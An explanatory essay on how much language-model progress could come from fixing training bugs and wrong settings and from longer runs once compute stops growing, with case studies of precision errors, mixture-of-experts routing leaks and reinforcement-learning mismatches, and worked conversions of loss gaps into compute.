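# How much AI progress could come from fixing training mistakes and training longer after compute stops growing

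## What could still improve when compute stops growing

Large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have improved partly because developers trained each generation with more computing power than the last. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. If training compute levels off, developers can still improve models by correcting mistakes in how they train and by letting training runs go on for longer. How much they would gain depends on what a training run consists of and which parts of it a shortage of chips would not affect.

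### What a training run costs

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them in two stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts the next token. After each batch of predictions, the training code nudges the parameters in the direction that would have reduced the errors. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes the pretrained model as a compressor of a very large body of data, from which developers then draw out particular abilities. They do much of this in the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the code makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's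 chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026), lists solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful assistant among the things models learn through RL.

Pretraining takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations. Predicting a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Learning from the error takes about 4 more, because the code must calculate how each parameter contributed to the error and how much of the error to pass back to the previous layer. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. This rule is approximate because it leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. Reinforcement learning takes more operations per token, because the model must generate its attempts (2 operations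 per parameter) before the code can learn from them (another 6). A long attempt may also earn only a single grade.

Multiplying the number of chips by the peak speed of each, the share of that peak the run achieves (its utilization), and the run's duration also gives the total. An Epoch AI essay on why compute growth may slow gives an example in which a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, perform around 10²³ operations in two months at 30% utilization. At that rate per chip, the 100-billion-parameter model above would need just under 4,000 chips to train in two months.

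This still leaves out the quality of the method. Two developers can spend identical compute and end up with very different models. Researchers deal with this through effective compute, which Epoch AI defines, in a newsletter post on software progress, as training compute times the efficiency gain from better algorithms and data. If this year's method needs 10²⁴ operations to reach what took 3 × 10²⁴ in some base year, the gain is 3. The whole then reads:

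effective compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × duration × efficiency of the method

The factors multiply, so doubling any one of them has the same effect, and a bug fix can be compared with a new data centre. In a compute plateau, the stock of chips stops growing and the first two factors stay fixed. Developers can still improve the other three by keeping the chips busier, running them for longer and training with a better method.

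Much of the growth in compute so far has come from increases in the number of chips and their speed, the two factors that would stop growing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, found that the number of chips in leading machines grew 1.6-fold a year, as did performance per chip. For training runs, Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* relays a breakdown by Epoch AI in which the number of chips grew 1.7-fold a year, chip speed 1.4-fold and run length 1.5-fold, which together give growth of about 3.6-fold a year. If the number of chips and their speed stopped growing, only the 1.5-fold annual growth from longer runs would remain, for as long as developers kept lengthening them.

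The formula is a simplification, because a method's efficiency can depend on the size of the run. Epoch AI cites an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of the apparent progress in methods therefore comes from using more compute, and that part would also stop if compute stopped growing.

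### Three meanings of "compute stops"

A legal cap on training compute would stop the largest training run from growing, even while the world's stock of chips continued to rise. The cap would limit the number of operations, which is the product of the first four factors, so a developer already at the cap would gain nothing from longer runs or higher utilization. Only the method could still improve, though researchers would have more and more chips for experiments to improve it.

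Alternatively, the total stock of chips could stop growing. A run could then last longer, but experiments, training runs and paying customers would have to share the same chips.

Growth in the compute stock could also slow instead of stopping. At 1.3 times a year, the stock would still grow 3.7-fold in five years, and none of that increase would come from better training.

From here on, a plateau means that the total stock of chips, measured by combined speed, stops growing. Replacing old chips with faster ones therefore counts as growth. As a simplification, the largest training run also keeps the same share of the stock. Epoch AI points out that a lab whose total compute grows more slowly could still raise its training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by moving chips from other work to training. That gain would end once there were few chips left to move. The assumption of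 a flat stock matters most for research, because researchers would have to test every new idea on the chips they already have.

Assuming that compute stops growing is harsher than it may appear, because compute would keep growing even if spending on chips stayed flat. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that the stock tripled during that year. So about 13 million were added in 2025. If buyers repeated that purchase every year and chips never improved, the total would reach about 33 million at the end of 2026 and 47 million a year later. For the stock to stop growing, purchases would have to fall until they only replaced the chips that wear out.

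### Why growth might stop

Compute was still growing in late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page in November, computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. The amount of capacity that chip makers add each quarter has risen about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

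The most developed argument for a slowdown concerns lead times, the delay between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. Because investors don't know what returns to expect, Epoch AI expects them to scale up perhaps tenfold at a time and check the revenue from the resulting products before deciding on the next step. Each step takes longer than the one before. A lab can rent up to a few thousand chips almost at once, but it has to buy tens of thousands, which takes about half a year. Hundreds of thousands often require a new data centre, which takes one to two years, or two to three for the largest sites. At around $300 billion of investment, existing chip factories may no longer be enough, and a new one takes four to five years. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, although a later passage in its essay implies eight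 months. If the trend at the time of writing had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times delay that to about 2035.

This argument supports slower growth but gives no reason to expect a halt. The delays are also uncertain. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while one to two years is typical. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power still grew around fourfold in 2025, so any slowdown from these delays was not yet large.

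Physical shortages are easier to observe. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) reports an industry analyst's view that power, grid connections, memory and chip manufacturing all limit supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page lists high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory beside an AI processor) and advanced packaging (the step that joins the two) as two bottlenecks on chip production in 2025. But the stock still tripled that year. Such shortages limit how fast the stock grows, but they seem unlikely to stop its growth on their own.

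A shortage of money could do more to stop compute growth. Spending on AI chips and data centres was heading for an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product, and Epoch AI finds that capital spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies leading the construction. Epoch AI does not expect a "wall", partly because the stock of chips can grow for years on flat spending. The stock would stop growing only if spending fell steeply, which might happen if investors lost patience.

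The remaining possibility is a political limit. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime in which states would ban training runs above a compute threshold, move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips. This would cap the largest run without necessarily freezing the total stock of chips. It would also restrict research into more efficient training, and so block much of the progress still possible under a compute cap. OpenAI has proposed a different kind of limit, based on perplexity, a measure of how well a pretrained model predicts text. Developers would commit not to cross a given level until they had better means of monitoring AI behaviour. The limit would apply whether a developer reached that level by fixing a bug or by buying more chips. Developers could get round it with reinforcement learning because, as Kaplan notes,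 the measure does not depend on that stage of training.

### Where the question comes from

The suggestion that ordinary mistakes might matter this much came out of a debate about why AI progress had not slowed down. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel posed that question in 2026 in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, which offered $20,000 in prizes for short essays on any of four questions. He recalled two reasons to expect a slowdown. First, as tasks get longer, a model must do days' worth of work before anyone can grade the result, so each operation spent on reinforcement learning yields less feedback. Second, developers had already raised the compute for reinforcement learning by several factors of ten between GPT-4 and OpenAI's later reasoning models, o1 and o3, and could not quickly repeat that increase. Patel was asking about the falling returns from reinforcement learning while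 compute was still growing, and did not address a halt in the supply of chips.

In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke writes that developers may have learned to use their existing chips far more efficiently. He thinks the efficiency of complex software, such as the training code for a leading model, usually depends much more on the number of "boneheaded mistakes" in it than on the number of brilliant ideas. His example is a reported numerical precision error in the first GPT-4 training run, and he thinks fixing bugs like it could "plausibly" outweigh the increasing compute needed to train on longer tasks.

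Goedecke says only "plausibly", and his evidence is one anecdote, which he first saw in a tweet, with no measurement of the error's effect. He also offers two explanations that don't require any gain in efficiency: people are poor judges of intelligence near or above their own, and recent models may have gained persistence or familiarity with their tools more than raw ability. He doubts that anyone, even inside the labs, knows how much of a run's compute is wasted on bugs. If he is right, nobody can confirm his main claim either. That claim is also about past progress, and he doesn't forecast what would happen if new chips stopped arriving.

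12 Grams of Carbon's *Why is AI still scaling?*, another answer to Patel, reads the same history differently. It credits simultaneous improvements at every stage, from more compute and better data in pretraining to better products around the model. On this view, part of the progress came from more compute and would end when compute stops growing. The prize did not settle the matter, since Patel received over 600 essays and none of the three winners had chosen this question.

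Developers' data so far give little direct support to Goedecke's view. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, calculate that the prediction error of OpenAI's pretrained models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term investments in research and compute. That research could include correcting many mistakes, but OpenAI does not itemise it.

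### Bugs, wrong settings and new methods

"Mistake" is too vague a term to quantify, so it helps to distinguish implementation bugs and wrong settings from new methods. An implementation bug makes the training code do something engineers did not intend, such as losing small values when it adds up a long list. A wrong setting wastes compute even though the code works as intended. Examples are a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) that is too low, or a model too large for the number of tokens it is trained on. A new method is a previously unknown technique, as the transformer once was. Engineers find bugs by comparing what the code does with what they intended, and they find wrong settings by trying other values, which takes experiments and therefore chips. Neither procedure will turn up a new method.

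Epoch AI thinks most progress in AI software may come from better data, which falls into two of these categories. Correcting a poor mixture of familiar sources fixes a wrong setting, while a new technique for generating artificial training text is a new method. Published estimates rarely separate the two.

It matters just as much whether a gain comes once or keeps coming. Suppose that a bug wastes half the compute of every run. Fixing it doubles effective compute. A year later the bug is still fixed, and there is no second doubling to be had. Suppose also that new methods make training 1.5 times as efficient each year, a figure chosen only for illustration, since estimates of the real rate vary enormously. With the fix made during the first year of a plateau, effective compute develops as follows, starting from 1:

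| Years into the plateau | Bug fix alone | New methods alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 7.6 | 15.2 |

Gains from new methods add up to more than the gain from fixing the training mistake before the end of the second year. Like the fix, lengthening a run gives a one-time gain. Going from three months to six doubles the compute, but doubling it again takes a year-long run.

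A team that fixes four bugs a year, each for a 10% gain, will improve by a factor of 1.46 a year and may well call it algorithmic progress. But if all the bugs together waste three quarters of the compute, fixing them can never yield more than a fourfold gain. Past progress of the kind Goedecke describes could have come from fixes like these, and nobody could tell from its speed how many bugs were left. New code brings new bugs, so there may always be more to fix, but fixing those only recovers what the new code should have delivered. An estimate that credits a new method with its full value and then adds the later fixes counts the same gain twice.

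## Finding the errors in a training run

Many failures in a training run are obvious because the run stops. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a talk from Argonne National Laboratory, lists 419 failures in the 54 days Meta spent training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips. Software restarted the run automatically after 99% of them. Bugs that let the code keep running are harder to find. A model still improves when some of the numbers in its training are wrong, but less than it should, and its developers have no correctly trained copy to compare it with.

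Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives an unusually full account of one such bug. The company, which publishes open AI models, was training SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 384 H100 chips. After about 1 trillion of a planned 11 trillion tokens, engineers compared it with versions of an older model, SmolLM2, saved at the same point in training. SmolLM2 had 1.7 billion parameters and a worse mixture of data, yet it was performing better. Nothing in SmolLM3's own records had looked wrong, because its loss (the average prediction error) was falling and its benchmark scores were rising.

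The engineers suspected the code that split each layer's weights between two chips, because SmolLM2 had fit on one chip and had never used that code. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without the split, and the split version did worse. It did worse because both chips generated their starting weights from the same seed, the number that determines a random sequence, so the two parts of each layer began with matching values instead of independent ones. The engineers changed a few lines of code to add each chip's number to its seed, then restarted the run from the beginning.

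They found the cause within a day of noticing the gap. Earlier tests had missed it because all the trial runs at 3 billion parameters also used the split. Those trials compared one design with another, and the bug held back both, so the results made sense and didn't reveal it.

### Information from later tokens

Some bugs make a model look better than it is. One group affects mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. A component called the router scores how well each token suits each expert. In a scheme called token choice, each token goes to the experts with the highest scores for that token. Some experts can then receive far too many tokens, which overloads the chips that hold them, while others receive too few to learn much.

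Expert choice avoids this by giving every expert the same number of tokens, the ones that score highest for it. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists a second advantage, that some tokens can receive more experts than others. But a language model is supposed to predict each token from the earlier ones alone, and under expert choice, whether an expert processes a token depends on the scores of all the other tokens, including later ones.

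A four-token example is enough to show the problem. Suppose two experts, A and B, each take two tokens. The table gives each token's score for A, and its score for B is one minus that. The two sentences differ only in the third word.

| Token | Score for A in "The cat sat there" | Expert | Score for A in "The cat ran there" | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.9 | A | 0.9 | A |
| cat | 0.6 | B | 0.6 | A |
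| sat / ran | 0.8 | A | 0.3 | B |
| there | 0.1 | B | 0.1 | B |

The word "cat" has the same score in both sentences, but it goes to expert B if the next word is "sat" and to expert A if the next word is "ran". During training, the model can learn to predict the word after "cat" from which expert processed "cat". When the model writes text for a user, the next word doesn't exist yet, so it can't affect which expert processes "cat". *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) describes the same outcome, a model that relies on information it won't have in use.

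Token dropping can leak information too. Here tokens go to the experts they suit best, but each expert has a limited number of places, and when too many tokens arrive, the code drops those with the lowest scores. A dropped token skips the expert. Suppose expert A has two places. In "The cat sat there", three tokens score higher for A than for expert B, so the code drops "cat", which has the lowest score of the three. In "The cat ran there", only two tokens score higher for A, so "cat" keeps its place. Whether A processes "cat" therefore depends on a later word, because the code ranks tokens by score. If it filled the places in reading order, a later word could never displace an earlier one.

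In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) calculate how much information expert choice could leak. The amount is at least K × log₂((1 − R)/R) bits per token in each layer, where K is the average number of experts per token and R is K divided by the total number of experts. With 2 experts out of 16, that is 2 × log₂ 7, or about 5.6 bits. Nine layers could leak about 50 bits per token, and 15 bits are enough to pick one token out of a vocabulary of 32,000.

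The routing could carry those 50 bits, but a real model may use much less. Wang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, also trained a model with 2 billion parameters and varied the size of the block from which experts drew their tokens. When they cut the block to 512 tokens, the loss fell abnormally, by about 10%. When they shuffled tokens between blocks before the selection, so that most of a token's neighbours were in other blocks, the abnormal drop disappeared. This is good evidence of a leak, but the size of the drop suggests that the model exploited only part of it, since a model that could simply copy the next word would have a loss near zero. Dwarkesh Patel's flashcards, *Pretraining parallelisms and failed runs*, explain that the model copies the answer and learns nothing useful, which describes the extreme case.

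A partial leak may be worse in practice, because it is easier to mistake for progress. An engineer who chose between two designs by their loss would choose the one that leaks. Wang and colleagues similarly object that leakage prevents reliable evaluation of the model. Their alternative keeps token choice and adjusts the scores of overloaded experts using only the loads from earlier batches, so no later token can affect an earlier one.

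Expert choice is fine in a part of a model that only reads the input, because that part has access to the whole text anyway. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) mentions a version of Google's T5 model that used expert choice there and token choice in the part that writes the output.

In *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, Patel repeats a rumour that expert choice explains why Meta's Llama 4 was underwhelming. He adds that token dropping was "apparently" an issue with Google's Gemini 2 Pro, but gives no further detail. The notes come from a conversation with someone he does not name.

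There is slightly more evidence about Llama 4. According to Meta's announcement, quoted in Lockwood's *Llama 4*, each token goes to one shared expert and one of 128 others. That fits token choice, since under expert choice a token may go to several experts or none. PyTorch's *MetaShuffling*, a post about running Llama 4 efficiently, also works with token choice. But both describe the finished model, and Patel's notes describe expert choice as something a developer might use only in training. Meta's description is therefore compatible with the rumour but doesn't confirm it.

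### Sums that stop growing

A second group of bugs comes from rounding. Chips calculate faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, but 16-bit numbers have fewer digits. The two common 16-bit formats are FP16 and BF16. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) lists 10 binary digits after the leading one for FP16 and 7 for BF16. BF16 uses the other three bits to cover a wider range, so fewer numbers are too large or too small to store.

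FP16 has 11 significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2¹¹, or 2,048. From there to 4,096 it can represent only even numbers. Suppose a program keeps a running total in FP16, starting at zero and adding 1 each time for 10,000 additions. The total is correct up to 2,048. The next result should be 2,049, which is halfway between 2,048 and 2,050, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to the neighbour whose last stored binary digit is zero, which is 2,048. The same thing happens at every later addition, so the final total is 2,048, about a fifth of the correct total. Patel's notes use this example but put the stall at 1,024 and the error at a factor of ten. The total doesn't stall there, because FP16 can represent 1,025 exactly.

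| Format | Binary digits after the leading one | Whole numbers exact up to | Result of adding 1 ten thousand times |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 23 | 16,777,216 | 10,000 |
| FP16 | 10 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| BF16 | 7 | 256 | 256 |

The order of addition also matters. If the program adds the ones in a hundred groups of a hundred and then adds the group totals, FP16 gives 9,936, which is less than 1% off.

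In a training run the numbers are gradients, the corrections that each chip computes from its own share of the data. After each batch the chips add their gradients together in an operation called an all-reduce. Once the running total is large enough, small contributions are lost, and the parameters move by the wrong amount. These errors all go in the same direction, whereas ordinary rounding errors go up about as often as down and mostly cancel over many steps. Patel's source describes this as the difference between bias, which compounds, and variance, which can average out.

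According to the same notes, OpenAI "apparently" did these sums in FP16 at first when it trained GPT-4, which made training slow. Goedecke built his argument about boneheaded mistakes on this precision error. The story is second-hand, and Patel's flashcards list it as a rumour, alongside those about Llama 4 and Gemini. The mechanism is sound, but a fivefold error requires adding thousands of similar numbers one after another. Chips that add the numbers in small groups first would lose much less precision, and Patel's notes elsewhere describe clusters that work that way.

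There is better evidence for a summation fault in GPT-4.5's training, because OpenAI staff described it. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a summary of their discussion, traces it to the sum function in PyTorch, a widely used programming library. The function sometimes produced wrong results without an error message, and the team had to do a lot of debugging to isolate the fault. ZenML's *Training and deploying GPT-4.5* adds that the fault appeared rarely but consistently throughout the run. A short test can easily miss a fault like that. Neither summary quantifies its effect on the model.

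### Two programs that should agree

Reinforcement learning adds another source of error because developers usually run the model in two programs, one that generates attempts as fast as possible and one that trains the model on them. The learning rule assumes that the attempts came from the model it is adjusting, but *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) explains that the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same text even before any training. One may round an intermediate result to BF16 before the next operation while the other keeps it in 32 bits, so their final BF16 results can differ. Such mismatches can make training unstable or cause the model's performance to collapse.

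Patel's source says that this drift does not matter when a company is only serving users. That may help explain why it escapes notice, since a generation program can work well for customers and still be unsuitable for training. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* attributes the drift to BF16 and recommends going back to FP16, whose steps are eight times finer and absorb most of the small differences. FP16 was the format at fault in the GPT-4 story because it is too coarse for long sums, but in reinforcement learning it would replace a coarser format.

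Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, describe a mismatch that the usual check misses. The learning program keeps a master copy of the weights in 32 bits and sends a BF16 copy to the generating program. For a weight of 0.02, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart, while a typical learning step in their setting changes the weight by around a millionth. The master copy therefore changes at every step, but the BF16 copy doesn't change until about 60 steps have pushed the weight in the same direction.

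In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, only 0.4–0.5% of the rounded weights changed at each step. The program generating the attempts was in effect running a model 50 to 150 steps old. In one experiment on 64 logic puzzles, a single learning step raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.84 when that program used 32-bit weights. With rounded weights, accuracy stayed at 0.19 for three steps.

Developers check whether the two programs agree, but the learning program also rounds the weights to BF16 before it calculates probabilities, so the check compares two results computed from the same rounded weights. The average difference in log-probability between those results stayed near 0.01 per token throughout training, while the difference between the master copy and the rounded copy grew to between 0.10 and 0.45. All six open-source training frameworks that Gao and Gao examined round the weights this way,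 and none of them calculates the difference between the master and rounded copies.

Their repair rounds each weight up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct, and makes the learning program use exactly the copy that generated the attempts. In 25 matched pairs of runs, the repaired version finished more than a point ahead in 18 and behind in one, with an average accuracy gain of 6.1 percentage points. The results come from an October 2026 preprint that tested models of at most 4 billion parameters, and other researchers have had little time to check them. On one task the old delay helped, apparently because it smoothed the learning. The problem also disappears with larger learning steps, so not every developer would see this gain.

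### How engineers look for bugs

The check that takes the least compute is to repeat a short run and confirm that the numbers are identical. Foreman's team builds on a training library that other people maintain, and it imported their changes 46 times in seven weeks. After each import, the team runs 50 training steps with fixed data and a fixed seed. The loss, gradient size and peak memory use must match the previous version exactly. If they don't, the engineers search the imported changes for the one responsible. This bitwise check catches very small alterations but misses any bug that was already in the old version. It also fails for harmless reasons, since adding numbers in a different order can change the result, as in the FP16 example.

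Deliberate changes need a different kind of test, because they are supposed to alter the result. The standard method is to train a small reference model with the current recipe, change one thing, train it again and compare. Hugging Face's rule is never to change anything without first testing that it helps, and each successful change becomes part of the recipe for the next comparison. Patel's source also stresses discipline in combining improvements, because each may introduce a small bias and these biases add up.

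Testing one change at a time can miss a repair that needs two changes together. Gao and Gao's repair combined unbiased rounding with training on the rounded copy. Several runs collapsed when they used the unbiased rounding alone, and nothing improved when they only trained on the rounded copy, so an engineer who tested the two changes separately would have rejected both.

Small runs also don't reveal faults that depend on size or length. SmolLM3's training speed had been steady in the trials but dropped sharply within hours of its first launch. The engineers eventually reproduced the drops on a single machine, which ruled out broken hardware. They then found that the drops shrank when they cut the planned number of steps from about 3 million to 32,000. The code that fed data to the chips was building an index that grew with the number of steps, and none of the trials had been long enough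 to show the problem.

Developers can check the large run by comparing its loss with a prediction. They train models of several sizes, fit a curve that relates loss to compute, and extend it to the size they plan. If the large run's loss ends up well above the curve, something is probably wrong. A loss well below the curve is also suspicious, because a bug that lets the model see later tokens lowers the loss. The method fails if every small run contained the same bug, since the whole curve then shifts and the large run still lands on it. Developers therefore need a reference from outside the current code. Hugging Face used saved versions of SmolLM2, and its engineers say that benchmark comparisons with those versions, not the loss curve, exposed the seed fault.

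Once engineers suspect a particular bug, they can usually test for it directly. To look for a leak, they can change the last word of a text and check that the model's predictions at earlier positions stay the same. To look for a failing sum, they can repeat it in 32 bits. Sometimes talking to the model is enough to find a bug. The benchmark scores of an early chat version of SmolLM3 had looked fine, but while testing it, Hugging Face's engineers noticed that it ignored requests to play a character such as a pirate. The code that prepared the data had deleted every system message, the part of a conversation that contains such instructions.

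### A few kinds of bug or endless new ones

Patel's source expected new problems to keep emerging at each larger scale of training, and pointed out that numerical precision alone can go wrong in a great many ways. He did not think that training runs fail in only about five ways. If they did, a developer that had dealt with all of them could expect smooth runs from then on. Patel's notes compare this possibility with the argument, made by some people who hope to cure ageing, that there are about five ways to die of old age and that curing those would nearly solve the problem.

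Hugging Face's engineers, who had already trained several generations of models, write that "each new run finds a fresh way to surprise you". Foreman similarly reports that his team had trained models with 2 billion and 20 billion parameters, but at 80 billion three different optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into adjustments) broke down within the first 14 steps. One of these failures wasted about 6,100 node-hours (a node is one machine in the cluster). Foreman blames BF16 arithmetic at that model's width rather than poor tuning, since all three optimizers failed alike. I would treat that diagnosis as tentative, because the remedy was to raise the learning rate slowly and limit the size of the gradients, which would also help if the learning rate had been too high.

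The case for a short list is that the same kinds of fault recur. The GPT-4 fault, the mismatch that Gao and Gao describe and perhaps Foreman's failure all came from using numbers with too few digits. When SmolLM3's loss looked noisy after a change to the data code, the engineers remembered a shuffling bug from a few years earlier, checked for a similar one and found it.

However, engineers who know about a kind of fault do not always recognize the next example of it. According to Gao and Gao, an earlier team had already worked out that BF16 rounding discards small updates. That team used the effect to send less data between programs, but did not consider that it might be harming the training. On this evidence, Patel's source has the stronger argument about individual bugs, even if there are few kinds of bug. The evidence is a handful of anecdotes, though, and a count of the bugs that one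 developer found in each of several successive runs would be stronger evidence.

During a compute plateau, the sources of new bugs matter more than how many kinds there are. One source is the growth in compute itself. Lockwood, in *GPT-4.5*, quotes OpenAI's Amin Tootoonchian as saying that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on precisely the software it had used for GPT-4. With a fixed stock of chips, developers would have less reason to rewrite their software for larger clusters, so fewer such bugs should appear. New methods would still require new code, which could introduce bugs. Longer runs would also expose faults like the one in SmolLM3's data index, which grew with the number of steps.

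## Measuring how much compute an error costs

Some errors raise a model's loss and others leave chips idle, so comparing them requires a common unit. Researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, which applies the idea of effective compute to a single change. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines it as the factor by which the change cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of performance.

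Engineers first train the same model with and without the fix and compare the final losses. They then use a curve of loss against compute for the unfixed method to estimate how much compute it would need to match the fixed run. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) did this for optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. At each model size, they trained AdamW, the standard optimizer, on several amounts of data and fitted a curve to the results. If another optimizer reached a certain loss with 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion according to the curve, the gain was 1.3. They compared only finished runs, because the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate falls towards the end of training.

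### A formula for the conversion

Without such a curve of their own, engineers can borrow a published one. The best known comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla project of 2022, in which Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. With the corrected coefficients that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, published, the formula is

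loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for a finite model and the third is the penalty for finite data.

The original coefficients were wrong because of two small mistakes. Hoffmann's team averaged the errors over its data points instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before it had found the best curve. The team also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The faulty fit implied that a model should see about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected fit gives about 20, which agrees with the team's other two methods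 and the ratio it used to train Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues had to recover 240 of the data points from a chart, so their coefficients also carry some error, but one of Hoffmann's lead authors has confirmed the fault in the original fitting. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later tested the results against perturbations and confirmed the advice on balancing model size and data.

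A loss gap measured in a study of learning rates can be converted into compute. A model with 610 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, finished with a loss of 2.591 under the usual schedule and 2.571 under a better one, a gap of 0.020. For that model size and 12.2 billion tokens, the formula gives a model penalty of 0.424 and a data penalty of 0.426, or 0.850 together. (The formula predicts a loss of 2.67, which differs from the measured loss because the text was different, so the calculation uses only the gap.) To match the better schedule, the usual one would need enough extra compute to reduce the combined penalty from 0.850 to 0.830. When a developer splits extra compute well between model and data, the combined penalty shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.178. The required increase is therefore a factor of (0.850/0.830)^(1/0.178), or about 1.14, which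 means 14% more compute.

The same gap corresponds to a much larger multiple of compute in a larger model. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, has penalties totaling only 0.157, and removing 0.020 of that would take about 2.2 times the compute. This estimate is much less certain because it depends heavily on the constant 1.8172, which has a standard error of 0.03. Varying that constant by 0.03 in either direction, with the others fixed, gives a range of 1.9 to 2.6 times. The calculation also assumes that the fix would lower the loss by the same amount at both sizes, which only an experiment could establish.

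*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute. The corrected formula gives nearly the same figure, 44%, for the 610-million-parameter model, but a factor of five for Chinchilla.

### The wrong balance of model and data

The best-known wrong setting in language modelling was the division of compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model. Later researchers, as summarised by Gundlach and colleagues, faulted this advice because Kaplan's team had used small models, left out the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into numbers, which makes up much of a small model), and raised the learning rate over the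 same number of initial steps in every run, whatever its size. Hoffmann's team concluded in 2022 that model size and the amount of data should grow at the same rate.

For each compute budget in the table below, the corrected formula gives the predicted loss for Kaplan's split, as Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct it, and the compute that would reach the same loss with the best split. The gains are calculated from these predictions, and nobody has measured them in matched training runs.

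| Training compute (FLOP) | Kaplan's split | Best split | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 7.7 billion parameters, 22 billion tokens | 2.8 billion, 60 billion | 1.4 |
| 10²² | 41 billion, 40 billion | 9 billion, 184 billion | 2.2 |
| 10²³ | 222 billion, 75 billion | 29 billion, 566 billion | 3.9 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion, 139 billion | 96 billion, 1.7 trillion | 7.7 |

The gain grows with compute because the two recommendations diverge. Gundlach and colleagues report a gain of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, but they used Hoffmann's rounded coefficients in the conversion formula. The corrected coefficients give about 2.4, so the rounded ones inflated the estimate by about half.

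The figures in the last two rows may be too low. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter from their fit because the losses were far higher than the formula could explain. Kaplan's split falls below that ratio at about 10²³ FLOP and above. On the other hand, few developers may have followed Kaplan's advice exactly, and Gundlach and colleagues say that the recipe is unknown for many models. In any case, correcting the split is a one-time gain that dates from 2022.

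### Learning rates and weak baselines

The better schedule in the worked example comes from *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the chip company Cerebras. Developers usually lower the learning rate to a tenth of its peak during training, as they did for GPT-3, Llama 2 and many other models. Bergsma and colleagues instead lowered it in a straight line to zero. Large steps early in training move the model away from its random starting point, but later the main obstacle is noise, because each batch is only a small sample of the text. Ever smaller steps average that noise over more batches. Longer runs spend a larger share of training in this noisy phase, so the schedule matters more for them.

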